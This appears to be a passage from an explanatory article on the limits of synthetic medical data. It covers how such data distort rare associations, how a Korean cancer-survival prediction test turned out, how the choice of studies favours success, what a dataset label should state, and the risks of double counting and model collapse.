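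The synthetic data reproduced rare combinations less accurately. In a study of heart attacks before the age of 46, 6 of the 1,191 people without a heart attack had high blood pressure, but the typical synthetic dataset had 13 such people. Based on the typical counts, the unadjusted odds ratio between high blood pressure and heart attack falls from about 66 in the real data to 28 in the synthetic data. The synthetic data still show a strong association in the same direction, but they greatly understate its size.

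Overlap improved when Kapar and colleagues synthesised only the variables that an analysis needed:

| Analysis | Overlap, all variables | Overlap, needed variables only |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of loneliness (47 variables, cut to 9) | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Risk of type 1 diabetes (19 variables, cut to 8) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Analysis of only the people with type 1 diabetes | 0.44 | 0.90 |

This seems to conflict with *Should we synthesize more than we need*, which tested seven generators on 12 medical datasets and found that extra variables did little or no harm. But Kapar and colleagues also calculated derived variables first, such as a total depression score, so the generator no longer had to reproduce every questionnaire item, and the improvement may have come from that step. A team with a planned analysis can do the same, but a team that is still searching does not know which variables it will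 need.

### A test at another hospital

Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, used a public Korean dataset to train models that predict seven-year survival after colorectal cancer surgery. They trained the models on 30,683 synthetic patients derived from three hospitals and tested them on 375 real patients from a fourth.

They tried 12 combinations of algorithm, sampling method and tuning goal, and scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve. Models trained only on synthetic data did worse than models trained on the fourth hospital's own patients in 10 of the 12 combinations. The drop was significant in three combinations, and no improvement was significant.

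Results were better when training began on synthetic patients and continued on 1,386 real ones. Scores rose in eight combinations, four of them significantly. In all four, the researchers had balanced deaths and survivors by discarding some survivors. This had weakened the hospital's own models, which scored 0.36 to 0.39 with balancing and 0.40 to 0.46 without resampling. The synthetic data therefore seem to have helped mainly when the hospital's model was trained on little real data.

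The synthetic patients also looked very different from the real ones:

| | Synthetic patients | Fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Stage IV cancer (spread to distant organs) | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Adenocarcinoma, the usual type | 55.6% | 97.2% |
| Cancer growing around nerves | 0.7% | 29.4% |

Some of these gaps may come from differences between the hospitals or in how they record tumours. But hospital differences do not easily explain why a group with eight times as much stage IV cancer had a third as many deaths. Only a comparison with the three source hospitals' records could show how much the generator contributed to the gaps.

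### How the choice of studies favours success

Most of these comparisons began with a question researchers had already chosen, and often with a published result. Azizi and colleagues picked their trial partly because they could reproduce its published analysis on the real data. This was sensible, because otherwise they could not have told a generator's error from their own, but choosing trials this way favours clean data and clear methods. Three of the paper's five named authors also worked for or part-owned a company that sells synthetic data technology. Kapar and colleagues were recommending the generator they tested.

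The bigger problem is that such studies test whether synthetic data reproduce a known finding, while the diabetes team needs to know whether a finding in synthetic data is real. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible associations are real, and the synthetic data show 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The team would find 18 real associations and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its findings would be true. Testing whether the same data reproduce 20 known findings would have given a success rate of 90%.

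*Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High-Performance Sport* (2025) reports a related problem with training data on athletes. Synthetic data gave suitable answers when the generator matched the original analysis, but further exploration was likely to give results inconsistent with the real data. In a fairer test of discovery, researchers would search synthetic records blind, submit every finding above a set threshold, and publish the share that holds up in new patients. The Japanese education platform did part of this, and about a third of its findings held up.

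### What a label should state

A label lets later users judge a dataset without repeating all this work. Koul and colleagues' documentation list covers how the data were made, but users also need to know what happened when someone tested them. This invented label is for the diabetes data:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 10,000 people with diabetes, treated from 2012 to 2022; people with no kidney test left out |
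| Generator | Type, version and settings; privacy noise; any rules that clinicians added |
| Replicas | Eight made from one trained network, five released, three discarded for implausible age patterns |
| Uses tested | Twelve drug associations compared with the source data, of which nine met the criteria; no test on new patients |
| Known faults | Too few kidney tests in patients with low filtration |
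| Withdrawal | If a patient becomes identifiable, if the source data prove wrong, or after two years without a new test |

The label should list both discarded replicas and failed tests. A user interested in a particular drug needs to know whether it was one of the three that failed.

Simulacrum's documentation already includes much of this. NHS England's *Characteristics of the Simulacrum and how it can be used* gives the version, the years of diagnosis and three suitable uses: learning about the registry, testing whether a study is feasible and writing code. It also says that Simulacrum has more men with ovarian cancer than the real data, and warns against using it to answer epidemiological questions or make clinical decisions.

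Such warnings can apply even to accurate data. *Generating high-fidelity synthetic time-to-event datasets to improve data transparency and accessibility* (2022) describes synthetic cancer survival data as accurate enough to give predictions consistent with the real data, but advises against using the synthetic data as a substitute for the real data.

An expiry date is useful because the source data keep changing. Kafatos and colleagues found that Simulacrum and the registry drift apart as staff update the real records. People can also withdraw their consent, as some participants had done in the cohorts Kapar and colleagues used. The data holder should decide in advance whether a withdrawal requires a new synthetic version. It cannot recall downloaded copies, so it should keep a list of users to notify.

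### When synthetic records lose their label

If a synthetic dataset is unlabelled, a reviewer can count the same patients twice. For example, if a reviewer mistook Azizi and colleagues' real and synthetic results for two separate trials, combining the hazard ratios for death would give 1.78, with an interval of 1.40 to 2.27. The interval from the real data alone was 1.11 to 2.20, so the evidence would look stronger and more precise than it is.

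Open releases make this easier to do by accident. Demuth and colleagues (2025) published synthetic placebo groups from multiple sclerosis trials as open datasets. These could help researchers plan new trials, but anyone who pooled them with the original trials would make the same mistake.

Synthetic records can also end up in the training data for the next generator. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the output became steadily worse. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round limited this decline.

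Patients with rare features can disappear from synthetic data even if every generator is unbiased. Suppose each generator produces 10,000 records and the next is trained only on those. Chance alone makes a rare feature more or less common each time, and once no record has the feature, it cannot return.

| Source patients with the feature | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
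| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | Less than 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

A biased generator can do more damage in a single step. If someone trained a new generator on 10,000 patients from the Korean dataset, about 70 of them would have cancer growing around nerves, compared with about 2,900 of 10,000 patients like those at the fourth hospital. Jang and colleagues tested only one such step in medicine, from synthetic patients to a prediction model, and further training on real patients recovered much of the lost performance.

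Anyone training a new model therefore needs to know which records are real. A separate label is easy to lose when someone copies or merges a table, so the hospital group should also mark every row, for example by starting each patient number with "SYN". It should keep the original records, because later generations of synthetic data cannot restore a group of patients that an earlier generation lost.
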